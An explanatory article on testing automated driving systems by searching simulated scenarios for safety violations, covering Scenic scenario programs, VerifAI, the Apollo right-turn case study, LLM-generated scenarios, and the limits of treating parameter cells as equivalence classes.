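# Searching simulated driving scenarios for failures of automated driving systems

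## Testing a driving system by trying to make it fail in simulation

An automated driving system (ADS) consists of the software and sensors that drive a vehicle. Strictly, the term covers only highly automated systems, but here it includes driver assistance such as automatic emergency braking, which researchers test in much the same way. One way to test such a system is to describe a traffic situation, leave some of its quantities open, and simulate many versions while an algorithm looks for settings in which the system breaks a safety requirement. Engineers call this search falsification because the requirement is a claim about every run of the system, and a single run that breaks it shows the claim to be false.

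Driving on public roads is a slow way to find rare failures. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, cite an estimate that it would take more than 11 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence, that a system is 20% safer than an average human driver. Some situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out just in front of the car, are too dangerous to stage in traffic. Simulated miles cost far less, and Waymo had reported more than 15 billion of them by the time of the survey. But most simulated miles can be as uneventful as real ones, so the choice of situations to simulate matters a good deal.

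### A right turn and a hesitating pedestrian

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) worked through a small case from start to finish. A car turns right at an intersection. A pedestrian starts to cross its path, stops partway, and then walks on. The car is the ego vehicle, meaning the system under test drives it. That system was Apollo 3.5, a January 2019 version of Baidu's open-source driving software.

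The researchers fixed most of the situation, including both starting positions and the pedestrian's walking speed of 1 metre per second. They left three quantities open:

- the delay before the pedestrian sets off, between 7 and 15 seconds;
- the distance the pedestrian walks before hesitating, between 4 and 7 metres;
- the length of the pause, between 1 and 3 seconds.

Each of these is a scenario parameter. Their allowed combinations make up the parameter space, which here is a three-dimensional box. Each point in the box has a value for every parameter and is a concrete scenario, which a computer can run as a test.

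The simulator reproduced a real test track in Concord, California, from laser scans and photographs. It computed the car's motion and sensor readings, and Apollo ran on those readings much as it would in a real car. Each run produced a trace, a record of positions, speeds and other signals over time. A run failed if the car's centre, which is 2.1 metres behind its front bumper, ever came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre. A precise requirement like this, which a trace either satisfies or violates, is called a specification.

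Of 1,294 concrete scenarios, about 2% violated the specification. In one violation, the pedestrian set off after 10.54 seconds, walked 4.50 metres and paused for 2.67 seconds, and the distance shrank to 2.23 metres. A concrete scenario that violates the specification is a counterexample, and all the counterexamples together form the failure region. Most of the counterexamples that Fremont and colleagues found lay in one cluster, with others scattered among the long starting delays. They concluded that a few manually chosen tests could not have revealed this pattern. That is plausible, but they judged it from a plot and did not compare the results with those of manually chosen tests.

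### Closed-loop simulation

The simulation of the right turn is closed-loop, so what the system does changes what it senses next. At each time step, the simulator sends the system an observation, such as a camera image or a lidar scan (a cloud of distance measurements from a laser). The system returns commands for steering, throttle and brake. The simulator then moves the car and everything else, and the new positions determine the next observation. If Apollo brakes half a second late, the car is further into the turn, and the pedestrian appears nearer and at a different angle in the next scan. A mistake can therefore lead to another mistake, or a later correction can make it harmless.

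*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) gives the error rate, (false positives + false negatives) / number of images, as the usual measure for scoring a yes-or-no detector on stored images. Unlike a simulation, the stored images stay the same whatever the detector reports. The error rate also gives every error equal weight, but for a braking system, missing an obstacle for one frame may change nothing if the obstacle is far away and may cause a crash if it is close.

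Their emergency-braking example shows how to separate the two. The specification required the car to stay more than 5 metres from an obstacle ahead. They first analysed the system with an imaginary detector that was always right, and then with one that was always wrong. The real detector's accuracy could affect safety only in situations where these two detectors led to different outcomes, so they examined it closely only in those situations.

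Closed-loop testing also avoids the need to define correct perception formally. Nobody has satisfactorily defined, in formal terms, what it means to recognise a pedestrian in any possible image, but a minimum distance can be specified in one line. For this reason Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, tested perception inside a complete driving system and applied the requirement to the system's behaviour. In one of their simulations, a neural network failed to detect traffic cones with an orange car behind them, so the ego vehicle changed lanes too late and hit the car. Testing the network on images alone would have revealed the missed cones but not the collision.

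Testing a whole driving system in simulation takes a lot of computing time because each result requires a complete simulated drive. Tests of single components are much easier to run in large numbers, and Zhong and colleagues treat the two kinds of test as complementary.

### The falsification loop

The documentation of a recent driving benchmark, ScenicRules' *Falsification of Driving Systems*, lays out the search as a repeating cycle. With record-keeping as a step of its own, it runs as follows:

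1. **Choose parameters.** An algorithm called a sampler picks a value for each scenario parameter.
2. **Simulate.** The simulator runs that concrete scenario with the driving system in the loop and produces a trace.
3. **Evaluate the trace.** A monitor program checks the trace against the specification. It often returns a robustness value as well, a number for how far the run was from a violation, or how far past it.
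4. **Record.** The program stores the parameter values with the result.
5. **Choose again.** The sampler picks the next point, and the cycle repeats until the tester has a counterexample or the budget runs out.

Samplers can be passive or active. A passive sampler ignores earlier results when choosing new values, for example by drawing them at random, while an active sampler might use those results to try more points near a run that almost failed. Both count as falsification in this literature.

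Fremont and colleagues described their right-turn scenario in Scenic, a language for specifying traffic situations, and ran the cycle with VerifAI, an open-source search toolkit. Their passive sampler drew each parameter evenly from its range and used none of the 1,294 results to choose other points. They kept the safe runs along with the failures because a run that passes by a few centimetres needs different follow-up from one that passes by several metres.

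The cycle is more complicated if a concrete scenario doesn't always produce the same trace, which can happen in practice. When the same researchers ran identical simulations five times, the car's paths were close together but not identical. The simulator was deterministic, so they attributed the variation to Apollo or to its connection to the simulator. A counterexample that barely violates the specification may therefore pass when rerun, and a scenario that barely passes may fail.

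### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

"Scenario" can mean a sentence, a family of tests or a single test. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three levels to distinguish these meanings, and matched them to stages of ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in road vehicles. The first level uses plain language, for experts discussing hazards. The second uses quantities with ranges, for engineers writing technical requirements, and the third uses exact numbers, for running on a test rig.

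| Level | Their motorway example | The right turn |
|---|---|---|
| Functional: a description in words | A car follows a truck in the right lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve | A car turns right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on |
| Logical: parameters with ranges | Ranges for lane width, curve radius and the position of each vehicle, with the truck ahead of the car | Delay 7–15 s, distance 4–7 m, pause 1–3 s |
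| Concrete: one value for each parameter | One lane width, one radius, one position for each vehicle | Delay 10.54 s, distance 4.50 m, pause 2.67 s |

A logical scenario may also include probability distributions and relations between parameters, such as between lane width and curve radius. To become a test case, a concrete scenario also needs a description of the expected behaviour, which the specification provides in falsification.

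A scenario program formally describes a traffic situation but leaves some quantities open, giving each a range or probability distribution. It belongs at the logical level, but a computer can draw concrete scenarios from it directly. It can also leave open choices that aren't numbers, such as the location. In *ScenicRules*, the benchmark paper, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) show a program that picks any four-way intersection on the map and any lane leading into it. They also used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to turn summaries of real collision reports into Scenic programs. Each took about 30 seconds, and most needed only minor corrections by hand.

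Going from the logical level to the concrete one requires choosing specific values, since a continuous range contains infinitely many. Menzel and colleagues cite an earlier proposal to choose them using equivalence classes, a method from ordinary software testing. An equivalence class is a set of inputs that a tester expects a program to handle in the same way, so that one member can stand in for all of them. If a ticket machine charges a reduced fare below the age of 18, the ages fall into two classes, and a careful tester tries one age from each, plus 17 and 18, where the classes meet. Menzel and colleagues say that the proposal generates tests systematically but provides no way to determine how much testing is enough. Falsification instead chooses the values by searching.

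### Verification, failure probabilities and replay

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses one notation for several related tasks. Let $x$ be everything the tester can vary, $f(x)$ the resulting trace, and $\psi$ the set of traces that satisfy the specification. Falsification looks for any one $x$ with $f(x) \notin \psi$.

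Formal verification has to prove that $f(x) \in \psi$ for every $x$ by reasoning about a mathematical model of the system. If it succeeds, no counterexample exists within that model. Falsification needs no such model because it can treat the system as a black box that turns inputs into traces. However, it can show only that the system violates a specification, not that the specification always holds. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) mentions the name "semi-formal verification" for such methods, which combine a formal specification with a best-effort search. As of 2021, Zhong and colleagues knew of no method that could formally verify a whole ADS. Existing proofs covered a single component, such as the planner, or a simple situation under restrictive assumptions.

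Estimating a failure probability also requires a distribution $p(x)$ that describes how often each situation occurs in traffic. The failure probability is the chance that $f(x) \notin \psi$ when $x$ is drawn from $p(x)$. The 2% from the right turn is not such a probability, because the sampler drew delays evenly between 7 and 15 seconds. That range was chosen to suit the experiment, and real pedestrians' delays can fall outside it.

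Suppose that in a recorded drive the driver stopped and the pedestrian walked on. If the system under test does not stop when the drive is replayed, the recording has no camera images from the car's new position and does not show what the pedestrian would have done. Zhong and colleagues point out that simulation based on recorded data therefore becomes unrealistic soon after the ego vehicle leaves its original path. A simulator can compute the missing sensor readings, but the pedestrian's reaction is harder to compute. In the right turn, the simulated pedestrian followed a fixed timetable and did not react to the car. Some other researchers give each vehicle and pedestrian its own control program, which responds to the situation at every step.

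### Origins in the testing of control systems

Researchers developed falsification for hybrid systems before applying it to self-driving cars. Hybrid systems combine continuous change with abrupt switches of mode, as a car does when it accelerates and shifts gear. Verifying such systems is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. According to *REAFFIRM* (2019), a paper on repairing faulty designs, engineers in practice prefer to collect counterexamples from a falsification tool and use them to refine the design.

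Two of these tools became standard. *S-TaLiRo* (Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, 2011) presented a Matlab toolbox that uses randomised optimisation to search models of control systems for the trace with the lowest robustness value. Breach is similar but uses a slightly different language for requirements. Neither tool was specific to driving, and one demonstration of S-TaLiRo used an industrial-size engine model.

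Neural networks that process camera images made this testing harder, because an image has vastly more possible values than a pedal position. Dreossi and colleagues describe their 2017 emergency-braking study as the first to falsify requirements of this kind on a closed-loop system containing a neural network. They used Breach for the vehicle and its controller, and a separate analyser for the image classifier. VerifAI followed in 2019 and used the language Scenic to describe the surroundings.

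The method is still used in much the same form. In 2026, Chang and colleagues used it to test two fairly simple driving programs in 200 common traffic situations and 27 near-accidents. Depending on the program and the group of situations, between 76.6% and 99.3% of the runs were counterexamples. These rates are higher than the 2% for the right turn partly because the systems and situations were different, and partly because the specification counted a run as a counterexample if it broke any one of a long list of rules, ranging from avoiding collisions to keeping passengers comfortable.

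## How a scenario program defines the space to search

The right turn with the hesitating pedestrian is written as a short program in Scenic, a probabilistic programming language. Scenic code looks much like Python, but an expression can stand for a random choice, so each run of the program can give a different concrete scenario. The program by Fremont and colleagues creates two objects, a car and a pedestrian. The table explains the simplified version they published, with points and ranges in the notation of later Scenic versions.

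| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `ego = EgoCar at (38.6, 183.9),` | Put the car under test at a fixed point on the map |
| `facing 10 deg relative to roadDirection,` | Turn it 10 degrees from the direction of traffic there |
| `with behavior DriveTo((40, 225.2))` | Give Apollo this destination and leave the driving to it |
| `ped = Pedestrian at (19.782, 225.680),` | Put the pedestrian at another fixed point |
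| `facing 90 deg relative to roadDirection,` | Point the pedestrian across the road |
| `with behavior Hesitate,` | Walk, stop, then walk on |
| `with startDelay Range(7, 15),` | Draw the delay before the first step, in seconds |
| `with walkDistance Range(4, 7),` | Draw the distance walked before stopping, in metres |
| `with hesitateTime Range(1, 3)` | Draw the length of the pause, in seconds |

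The original code wrote ranges as bare pairs such as `(7, 15)`. A bare pair now means a point or an offset, so anyone who reuses the old code has to change how it writes ranges.

The first six lines contain no random choice, and every concrete scenario shares them. `Range` makes all values in an interval equally likely, and Scenic draws the three values independently. If $t$ is the delay, $d$ the distance and $h$ the pause, the program defines the probability density

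$$p(t,d,h)=\frac{1}{(15-7)(7-4)(3-1)}=\frac{1}{48}$$

inside the box and zero outside it. The chance that a sample lands in some part of the box is the volume of that part divided by 48. Take the block with delays of 10 to 11 seconds, distances of 4 to 5 metres and pauses of 2.5 to 3 seconds, which contains the counterexample described earlier. Its volume is 0.5, so about 1% of samples land there, or roughly 13 of the 1,294.

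The draws are independent only because the program has a separate `Range` for each parameter. If a program draws a number, stores it as `x` and uses `x` for two parameters, the two are always equal, so the samples lie on the diagonal of a square instead of filling it. A tester can use a shared draw to make parameters depend on each other, for example to give slower pedestrians longer pauses. Scenic also has normal distributions, with or without cut-off points, and weighted choices from a list.

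### Relative placement

The fixed coordinates tie the pedestrian program to one corner of one test track. Scenic can also place objects relative to the road or to each other. *Scenic*, the journal paper on the language (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), gives a program for a badly parked car as an example. This program picks a random point on the part of the kerb visible from the ego vehicle. The phrase `left of spot by 0.5` then puts a car half a metre left of that point, and another line turns the car 10 to 20 degrees to either side of the road's direction.

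The half metre is the gap to the side of the car, but a simulator needs the position of the car's centre. That depends on the car's width, which depends on the model, which may itself be chosen at random. Scenic works out which property depends on which, calculates them in that order, and reports an error if the dependencies form a circle, so the tester only has to write down the relation. The relation holds for any kerb, so the location can also vary.

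### Behaviours and interrupts

The program also needs to specify how road users act after the simulation starts. Scenic does this with behaviours, which are functions that run alongside the simulation. At every time step, a behaviour can read the positions and speeds of everything in the simulated world and select actions, such as a throttle setting.

The behaviour `Hesitate` follows a timetable, but a behaviour can also react to the ego vehicle. In one example from the journal paper, a car waits until the ego vehicle is within 15 metres and then drives off. The researchers first tried to start their pedestrian at a set distance from the car too, but the equipment that moved the pedestrian dummy on the real track did not support this. They instead used a delay counted from the moment the car sets off. With a delay, a slow car may arrive after the pedestrian has crossed, and the run then tests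 very little. The pedestrian would step out in front of both slow and fast cars if a distance trigger were used.

An interrupt adds an exception to an existing behaviour:

```
try:
    do FollowLaneBehavior()
interrupt when self.distanceToClosest(Object) < 5:
    take SetBrakeAction(1)
```

This car follows its lane. At the start of each time step, Scenic checks whether anything is within 5 metres. If so, it suspends the lane-following, brakes fully for one step, and then resumes the lane-following where it left off. When a behaviour has several interrupts, later ones take priority over earlier ones, so collision avoidance can override overtaking, which overrides lane-following. A tester can take a normal driver from a library and add one fault, such as a sudden stop on entering a certain area, without rewriting the driver.

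One run of a Scenic program produces a starting scene and a policy, which is a function that maps everything that has happened so far to the road users' next actions. The program does not contain the paths that the road users will take, because these also depend on the simulator's physics and on what the driving system does.

### Requirements and rejected samples

Some random draws make no sense, such as two cars in the same place. Scenic by default requires that objects do not overlap, that they lie inside the permitted area and that they are visible from the ego vehicle. A tester can add further conditions with the keyword `require`. If `x` is uniform between 0 and 1, the line `require x > 0.5` makes it uniform between 0.5 and 1. In general, if $C$ is the set of draws that meet every requirement, the program's distribution becomes

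$$p(x \mid x \in C)=\frac{p(x)}{P(C)} \quad \text{for } x \in C,$$

and zero elsewhere.

Scenic produces this distribution by rejection sampling. It draws a complete scene, checks the requirements, and draws again if any of them fails. The accepted scenes follow exactly the right distribution, but the method is slow when few draws qualify. It needs $1/P(C)$ draws on average, so a condition that one draw in a thousand meets takes an average of a thousand draws per scene, and a condition with probability zero keeps it running forever. In the journal paper, Fremont and colleagues report that every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred draws, which took a few seconds. Scenic also rules out some positions in advance. For instance, a car that has to cross a junction within 10 seconds and cannot exceed 15 metres per second must start within 150 metres of it. This pruning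 could cut the number of draws by a factor of three or more.

Scenic can check requirements on what happens during a run only while the simulation is running, so each rejection wastes simulation time as well as a draw. With `require always`, a condition must hold at every time step, and with `require eventually`, it must hold at some point. Such requirements can also hide failures. For example, `require eventually ego in intersection` discards every run in which the driving system stops short of the intersection and never enters it, which a tester may well want to know about.

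### What VerifAI can steer

Scenic samples every `Range` itself, without using earlier results. To let an active sampler choose a value, the program must declare that parameter with `VerifaiRange(7, 15)` instead of `Range(7, 15)`. VerifAI then supplies the value and can base it on the results of earlier runs.

Suppose a tester lets the sampler choose the pedestrian's starting delay but leaves the pause as an ordinary `Range`. A delay of 10.5 seconds might lead to a violation when the pause is 2.7 seconds and a safe run when it is 1.2 seconds. The sampler receives only the delay and the two conflicting results, so it can learn which delays fail often but cannot search for long pauses. It also cannot control random choices inside behaviours. For example, one driver in the journal paper brakes with a slightly different force at every time step. Letting the sampler choose more parameters gives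 the search more control, but also more dimensions to cover.

VerifAI runs the falsification loop with a sampler, a simulator interface and a monitor, each of which the tester can replace separately. The tester defines the parameter space, which VerifAI calls the feature space, either as a list of ranges or with a Scenic program. For Scenic programs with moving road users, the simulator interface also passes back the state of the simulated world at every step. The monitor takes the specification as a formula, which for the right turn was $\mathbf{G}(dist > 2.5\ \text{m})$, with $\mathbf{G}$ meaning "at every moment". VerifAI records the parameter values of each violation in an error table and can also record those of the other runs in a safe table.

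The tables let users examine failures together. VerifAI can group similar entries or find the combinations of parameters along which the entries vary most.

### A crossing car in CARLA

For the journal paper, Fremont and colleagues used both tools to test an example driving program that comes with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The program plans and steers but has no perception, so the test left out errors in recognising objects. In the test scenario, the ego vehicle approaches an intersection to turn right and its traffic light changes to green, but a crossing car runs the red light. The crossing car slows down if it gets too close to a vehicle in front of it.

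Three things varied: the distance between the two cars at which the light changed (10 to 20 metres), the crossing car's speed (5 to 12 metres per second), and the location, which could be any four-way intersection on the map. The specification required the cars to stay more than 5 metres apart. The researchers ran the program 2,000 times on each of two maps. About 21% of the runs on one map and 17% on the other violated the specification.

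The distance at which the light changed mattered most. The paper reports most failures between 15 and 25 metres but gives the range as 10 to 20, so one of the two must be a mistake. The result for the locations is more useful. Some intersections were much harder than others, and the worst had four-lane roads and a turning radius of about 6.5 metres. When the researchers tested the driving program again at such intersections, the shape often brought both cars into the same lane at the same moment. The researchers had not written this merging conflict into the scenario program, and they found it because they had left the location open.

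### Other languages and later versions

OpenSCENARIO XML, a standard from the industry association ASAM, is a file format for describing what happens in a driving simulation. Many tools support it, including CARLA's ScenarioRunner, which can execute OpenSCENARIO files. Fremont and colleagues regarded Scenic as complementary to OpenSCENARIO because Scenic is a higher-level language.

M-SDL, the Measurable Scenario Description Language, is closer to Scenic. Like Scenic, it lets a tester state constraints and combine small scenarios into larger ones, and a single M-SDL scenario can stand for many concrete ones. In the journal paper, Fremont and colleagues, who were comparing their own language with a competitor, name three differences. Probability distributions are optional in M-SDL but basic to Scenic, Scenic can state geometric relations more directly, and M-SDL is only for driving, whereas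 Scenic has also been used to test an aircraft navigation system. In 2020 the group added that M-SDL had no open-source verification and debugging tools comparable to VerifAI. That may be out of date, because ASAM has since published a second standard, OpenSCENARIO DSL, which builds on M-SDL.

The version of Scenic in the journal paper is two-dimensional, so a single angle gives an object's orientation. Scenic 3, released in 2023, added three-dimensional shapes and positions, which matter when a parked van hides a child but not an adult. It also requires the word `new` before each object created, so older programs need editing. Recent work uses Scenic 3.1.0 with CARLA 0.9.15.

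### Generating programs with language models

Crash reports are an obvious source of material for scenario programs. *ScenicNL* (Elmaaroufi, Shanker and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to turn Californian reports of collisions involving automated vehicles into Scenic programs. It first prompts a model to simulate a discussion among three crash experts about which objects matter. It then generates questions about details missing from the report, such as speeds, and answers them with probability distributions where the report gives no figure. Finally, it writes the code in parts and feeds any compiler errors back to the model.

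About 90% of the resulting programs were valid Scenic, compared with 0 to 26% for simpler prompting methods. But the simpler methods had no compiler feedback, so it is unclear how much the staged questions contributed to the gap. Scenic experts rated how well the programs matched the reports at 4.1 out of 5, but only for easy reports, each with a single moving road user. The models were GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant, which are now long out of date.

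Newer language models can still fail to write scenario programs that run. *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected 123 descriptions from a driving competition, American crash data and United Nations vehicle regulations. With a plain prompt, Gemini 3 Flash produced no program that ran. The paper's system has the model write one component at a time, with similar pieces of existing code as examples, and 76% of its programs ran in the simulator. Human graders gave those that ran an average score of 76% for matching the description. Multiplying the two figures gives an overall accuracy of 58%.

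| System, all using Gemini 3 Flash | Programs that ran | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat2Scenic | 76% | 58% |
| ChatScene, which assembles stored pieces of code | 30% | 11% |
| NL2Scenic, which generates the whole program at once | 16% | 11% |

NL2Scenic comes from *David vs. Goliath* (2025), a comparison of language models of different sizes. Gao and colleagues ran both rival systems themselves, on descriptions they had chosen, so the differences may favor their own system. The breakdown of the matching score is more informative. Among programs that ran, the road layout scored 91% and the weather and time of day 96%, but moving objects scored only 58%. Errors in moving objects matter most for falsification, because a violation found in a program with such errors may belong to a situation that nobody meant to test.

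Language models often invent details and lose the structure of the map when they reconstruct crashes from reports, according to *SAFE Harnessing LLM for Scenario Driven ADS Testing from Multimodal Crash Data* (2026). *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) tries to recover the layout by giving the model the crash scene diagram along with the text.

It is hard to say whether the field is improving. ScenicNL's 90% refers to valid code and Chat2Scenic's 76% to programs that ran, and the two systems worked from different descriptions. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found no standard measures for evaluating generated scenarios.

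### What the program leaves out

A search can find failures only in situations that the scenario program can produce, no matter who or what writes the program. If $S$ is the set of those situations and $F$ is the set of all situations in which the driving system fails, the search can reach only $F \cap S$. More runs or a better sampler can reveal more of this overlap but cannot enlarge it.

The hesitating pedestrian always walks in a straight line at 1 metre per second, stops exactly once for no more than 3 seconds, and never turns back. However many samples are drawn from this program, they cannot show whether Apollo copes with a pedestrian who turns back halfway. Widening a range is easy, but somebody has to think of turning back and write it as a new behaviour before the search can include it.

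A language model can make such exclusions without anyone noticing. One program from Elmaaroufi and colleagues is based on a report of a collision between a Cruise automated vehicle and a cyclist. The report did not describe the cyclist's behaviour just before the collision, so the model set the braking force to between 90% and 100% of the maximum. This range excludes a cyclist who brakes gently, though it looks like a modest way to express uncertainty.

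A Scenic program can cover a broader range of situations by adding random noise to a recorded one, or by choosing at random among smaller scenarios such as a jaywalker, a parked car and a driver who runs a red light. Someone still has to write each of these.

Goyal, Griggio and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems*, go further and generate the situations themselves. They write a simplified model of traffic and list the conditions of interest, such as which vehicle changes lane. For each combination of conditions, a model checker, a program that explores the possible states of a model, tests the claim that the combination can never occur. If it finds a sequence of events that refutes the claim, that sequence becomes a scenario to simulate. This can produce combinations that nobody listed individually,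 which varying the parameters of a single scenario cannot do. But the scenarios can include only what someone has put in the traffic model. Their model described vehicles on a motorway, so it could generate many patterns of lane changes but no pedestrians.

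## When scenario parameters can stand in for equivalence classes

A tester can easily divide a ticket machine's inputs into equivalence classes because the machine has a written fare rule. *WebMAC* (2026), a testing tool for web software, automatically works out classes for each input and generates a test for each combination of classes.

Nobody can do the same for camera images or lidar sweeps, because no one knows how to write the condition that separates the images in which a system will recognise the pedestrian from those in which it won't. Two images can differ in only a few pixels and still belong to different classes. The number of possible images is a lesser obstacle, since a class can be any size.

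Dreossi and colleagues built VerifAI to search over parameters that describe the scene, such as the position and type of each vehicle, instead of over pixels. If there are only a few parameters, a tester can divide the parameter space into small cells, treat each cell as an equivalence class and simulate one concrete scenario from it. ISO TR 4804, a safety guideline for automated driving, mentions equivalence classes as a way to avoid excessive testing. Cheng and Yan (2021) point out in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* that the guideline does not define these classes mathematically.

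One simulation settles the verdict for a whole cell only if three things are true:

1. Every point in the cell gives the same verdict, pass or fail.
2. The parameters include everything that can change the verdict.
3. Running the same point again gives the same verdict.

### Cells with both verdicts

Suppose a car is travelling at $v$ metres per second when a pedestrian steps into its lane $d$ metres ahead and stands still. The car carries on for 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. These two values come from a simple driver model that de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, based on a United Nations regulation. The stopping distance is

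$$s(v)=0.35v+\frac{v^2}{2\times 6}.$$

At 13 m/s, the car travels 4.55 metres before braking and 14.08 metres while braking, so it stops in 18.63 metres. It hits the pedestrian if $d$ is smaller than that. The curve $d=s(v)$ is therefore the true failure boundary, with crashes below it and safe stops above it.

In this example, the speed ranges from 10 to 20 m/s and the distance from 10 to 40 metres. Dividing each range into five equal parts gives 25 cells, and the bottom row of the table shows the boundary across them.

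| Distance | 10–12 m/s | 12–14 m/s | 14–16 m/s | 16–18 m/s | 18–20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34–40 m | stops | stops | stops | stops | **mixed** |
| 28–34 m | stops | stops | stops | **mixed** | **mixed** |
| 22–28 m | stops | stops | **mixed** | **mixed** | crashes |
| 16–22 m | **mixed** | **mixed** | **mixed** | crashes | crashes |
| 10–16 m | **mixed** | crashes | crashes | crashes | crashes |
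| *Stopping distance* | 11.8–16.2 m | 16.2–21.2 m | 21.2–26.9 m | 26.9–33.3 m | 33.3–40.3 m |

In 16 cells, every point has the same result, so one test is enough. The other nine contain both passes and failures. If a tester simulates the midpoint of every cell, five of these nine pass. One of the five covers speeds of 12 to 14 m/s and distances of 16 to 22 metres. At its midpoint, 13 m/s and 19 metres, the car stops 37 centimetres short of the pedestrian. At one corner, 14 m/s and 16 metres, it hits the pedestrian at almost 8 m/s.

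Smaller cells help only partly. With ten divisions per parameter, 19 of the 100 cells are mixed, so the mixed share of the space falls from 36% to 19%, but the number of mixed cells more than doubles. (A steadily rising curve can cross at most $2n-1$ cells of an $n$ by $n$ grid, and the boundary here reaches that maximum on both grids.) *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* (2024) explicitly assumes that the difference between two points can be ignored when they are close enough. How close they must be depends on where the boundary runs, which the tester doesn't know in advance.

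A tester who knows which parameter changes make a scenario harder can get around this. Here, more speed and less distance always make a crash more likely, so the hardest point in a cell is the one with the highest speed and shortest distance. If the car stops there, it stops everywhere in the cell. But driving situations often lack such an order. In the right turn with the hesitating pedestrian, a faster car might get past before the pedestrian reaches its path, and Fremont and colleagues found no simple relation between the parameters and the failures.

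Cheng and Yan use the term "believed equivalence" when experts believe that the members of a class behave alike. The experts keep this belief until two tests in the class give different results. If the driving function is at fault, the developers correct it. Otherwise, they split the class in two or add a new category that separates the two tests.

They tried the cutting on a neural network for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car in front. Each input started as a single interval. After 10,000 test cases, their program had cut the car's own speed into 307 intervals, the distance to the car in front into 70 and the relative speed into 5. That makes 107,450 cells, so at least 90% of them contained no test. Two tests counted as alike only if the network's output fell into the same one of five levels, from strong braking to strong acceleration. This is a strict standard,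 and a plain pass or fail would probably have needed fewer cuts.

A second experiment, on lane keeping, gives more reason to doubt the cells. When the program tried to cut the range of the car's sideways speed before those of the other inputs, it had divided that range into 28 intervals after 1,000 test cases. When it tried sideways speed last, it never cut the range at all. The cells therefore depended on the order in which the program tried the inputs, as well as on how the network behaved.

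### Parameters left out

The braking example is constructed so that only its two parameters affect the outcome. If the pedestrian wore a patterned coat and the camera software took half a second longer to recognise them, the stopping distance at 13 m/s would grow from 18.6 to 25.1 metres. Six of the nine cells in which the car had always stopped in time would then contain crashes, although neither parameter had changed.

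The coat example is hypothetical, but studies do leave out such details. Zhong and colleagues reviewed 32 works that tested driving systems in realistic simulators. They list the colour of pedestrians' clothes as a parameter in only one of these works, and the texture of the clothes in none. None of the 32 varied temporary road changes, such as construction sites, which Zhong and colleagues consider very likely to cause malfunctions.

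De Gelder and Op den Camp measured how such omissions affect the verdicts. They examined UN Regulation 157, which covers approval of systems that keep a car in its lane without a human driving. The regulation describes three motorway situations with a few parameters each: a vehicle cuts in, a vehicle ahead moves out and reveals a slower one, or the vehicle ahead brakes.

The researchers took real examples of each from drone recordings of German motorways. They simulated four driver models against the other vehicles' recorded movements, and then against simplified movements rebuilt from the parameters. Because the recordings contained no collisions, the researchers repeated every example with ten starting gaps, from 2 seconds down to 0.2. If the parameters capture everything that matters, the recorded and rebuilt versions should give the same verdicts.

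Scenarios rebuilt from the parameters often did not give the same result as the recorded movements. In the cut-ins, the regulation's parameters imply that the other vehicle keeps a constant forward speed, and adding its average acceleration improved the agreement. Removing its sideways speed, so that it changed lanes instantly, generally caused many false failures because the ego vehicle had less time to react. When the vehicle ahead braked, the regulation's parameters were its starting speed, final speed and average deceleration. The rebuilt versions missed many failures that the recorded movements had caused, presumably because an average doesn't capture the moments of hardest braking.

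For one driver model in the braking situation, agreement was perfect when a time to collision of 1 second or less counted as a failure. But that model had failed in 4,819 of the 4,820 simulations with recorded movements, so agreement was almost guaranteed. De Gelder and Op den Camp conclude that the right parameters depend on the system under test, the type of situation and the criterion for failure. If they are right, parameters that are adequate for one version of the driving software may not be for the next. They recommend that the regulation require a justification for the parameters.

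Their driver models were formulas without cameras, so only the movements of vehicles could matter. Software that processes images can also react to colour, texture and light. In the VerifAI test where the neural network missed traffic cones in front of an orange car, the car's colour was one of the parameters. If every run had used a white car, the cells might have looked consistent, but the results would have held only for white cars. If the simulator had picked colours without recording them, the same positions and speeds could have led to a crash in one run and not in another. A tester who saw this contradiction would at least know to look for a missing parameter.

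### Runs that don't repeat

The stopping-distance formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and so does a simulation in which the driving program is deterministic and the simulator waits for its reply at every time step. Fremont and colleagues assumed in their method that each concrete scenario produces one trace, though they noted that this is not true of some simulators and driving systems. In their own repeated runs of Apollo, where the simulator and Apollo did not wait for each other, the same scenario produced different traces.

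A small change in timing can change the verdict. The car that stops 37 centimetres short at 13 m/s loses that margin if it starts braking 28 milliseconds later. If the delay varies by 50 milliseconds either way, the failure boundary becomes a strip 1 metre wide at 10 m/s and 2 metres wide at 20 m/s. The car always stops above the strip and always crashes below it, so repeating a run in either region adds no information. Inside the strip, each point has a probability of failure instead of a fixed verdict.

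The tester therefore needs to repeat the runs that come close to failing, and a few repeats may not be enough. A point that fails 30% of the time has a $0.7^5$, or about 17%, chance of passing five runs in a row.

### Grouping failures after the search

Even if the cells are not equivalence classes, the parameters are useful as coordinates. A sampler can vary them, and an engineer can use them to report where in the parameter space a failure happened. Once there are enough counterexamples to show which ones belong together, the engineer can define the classes from those results.

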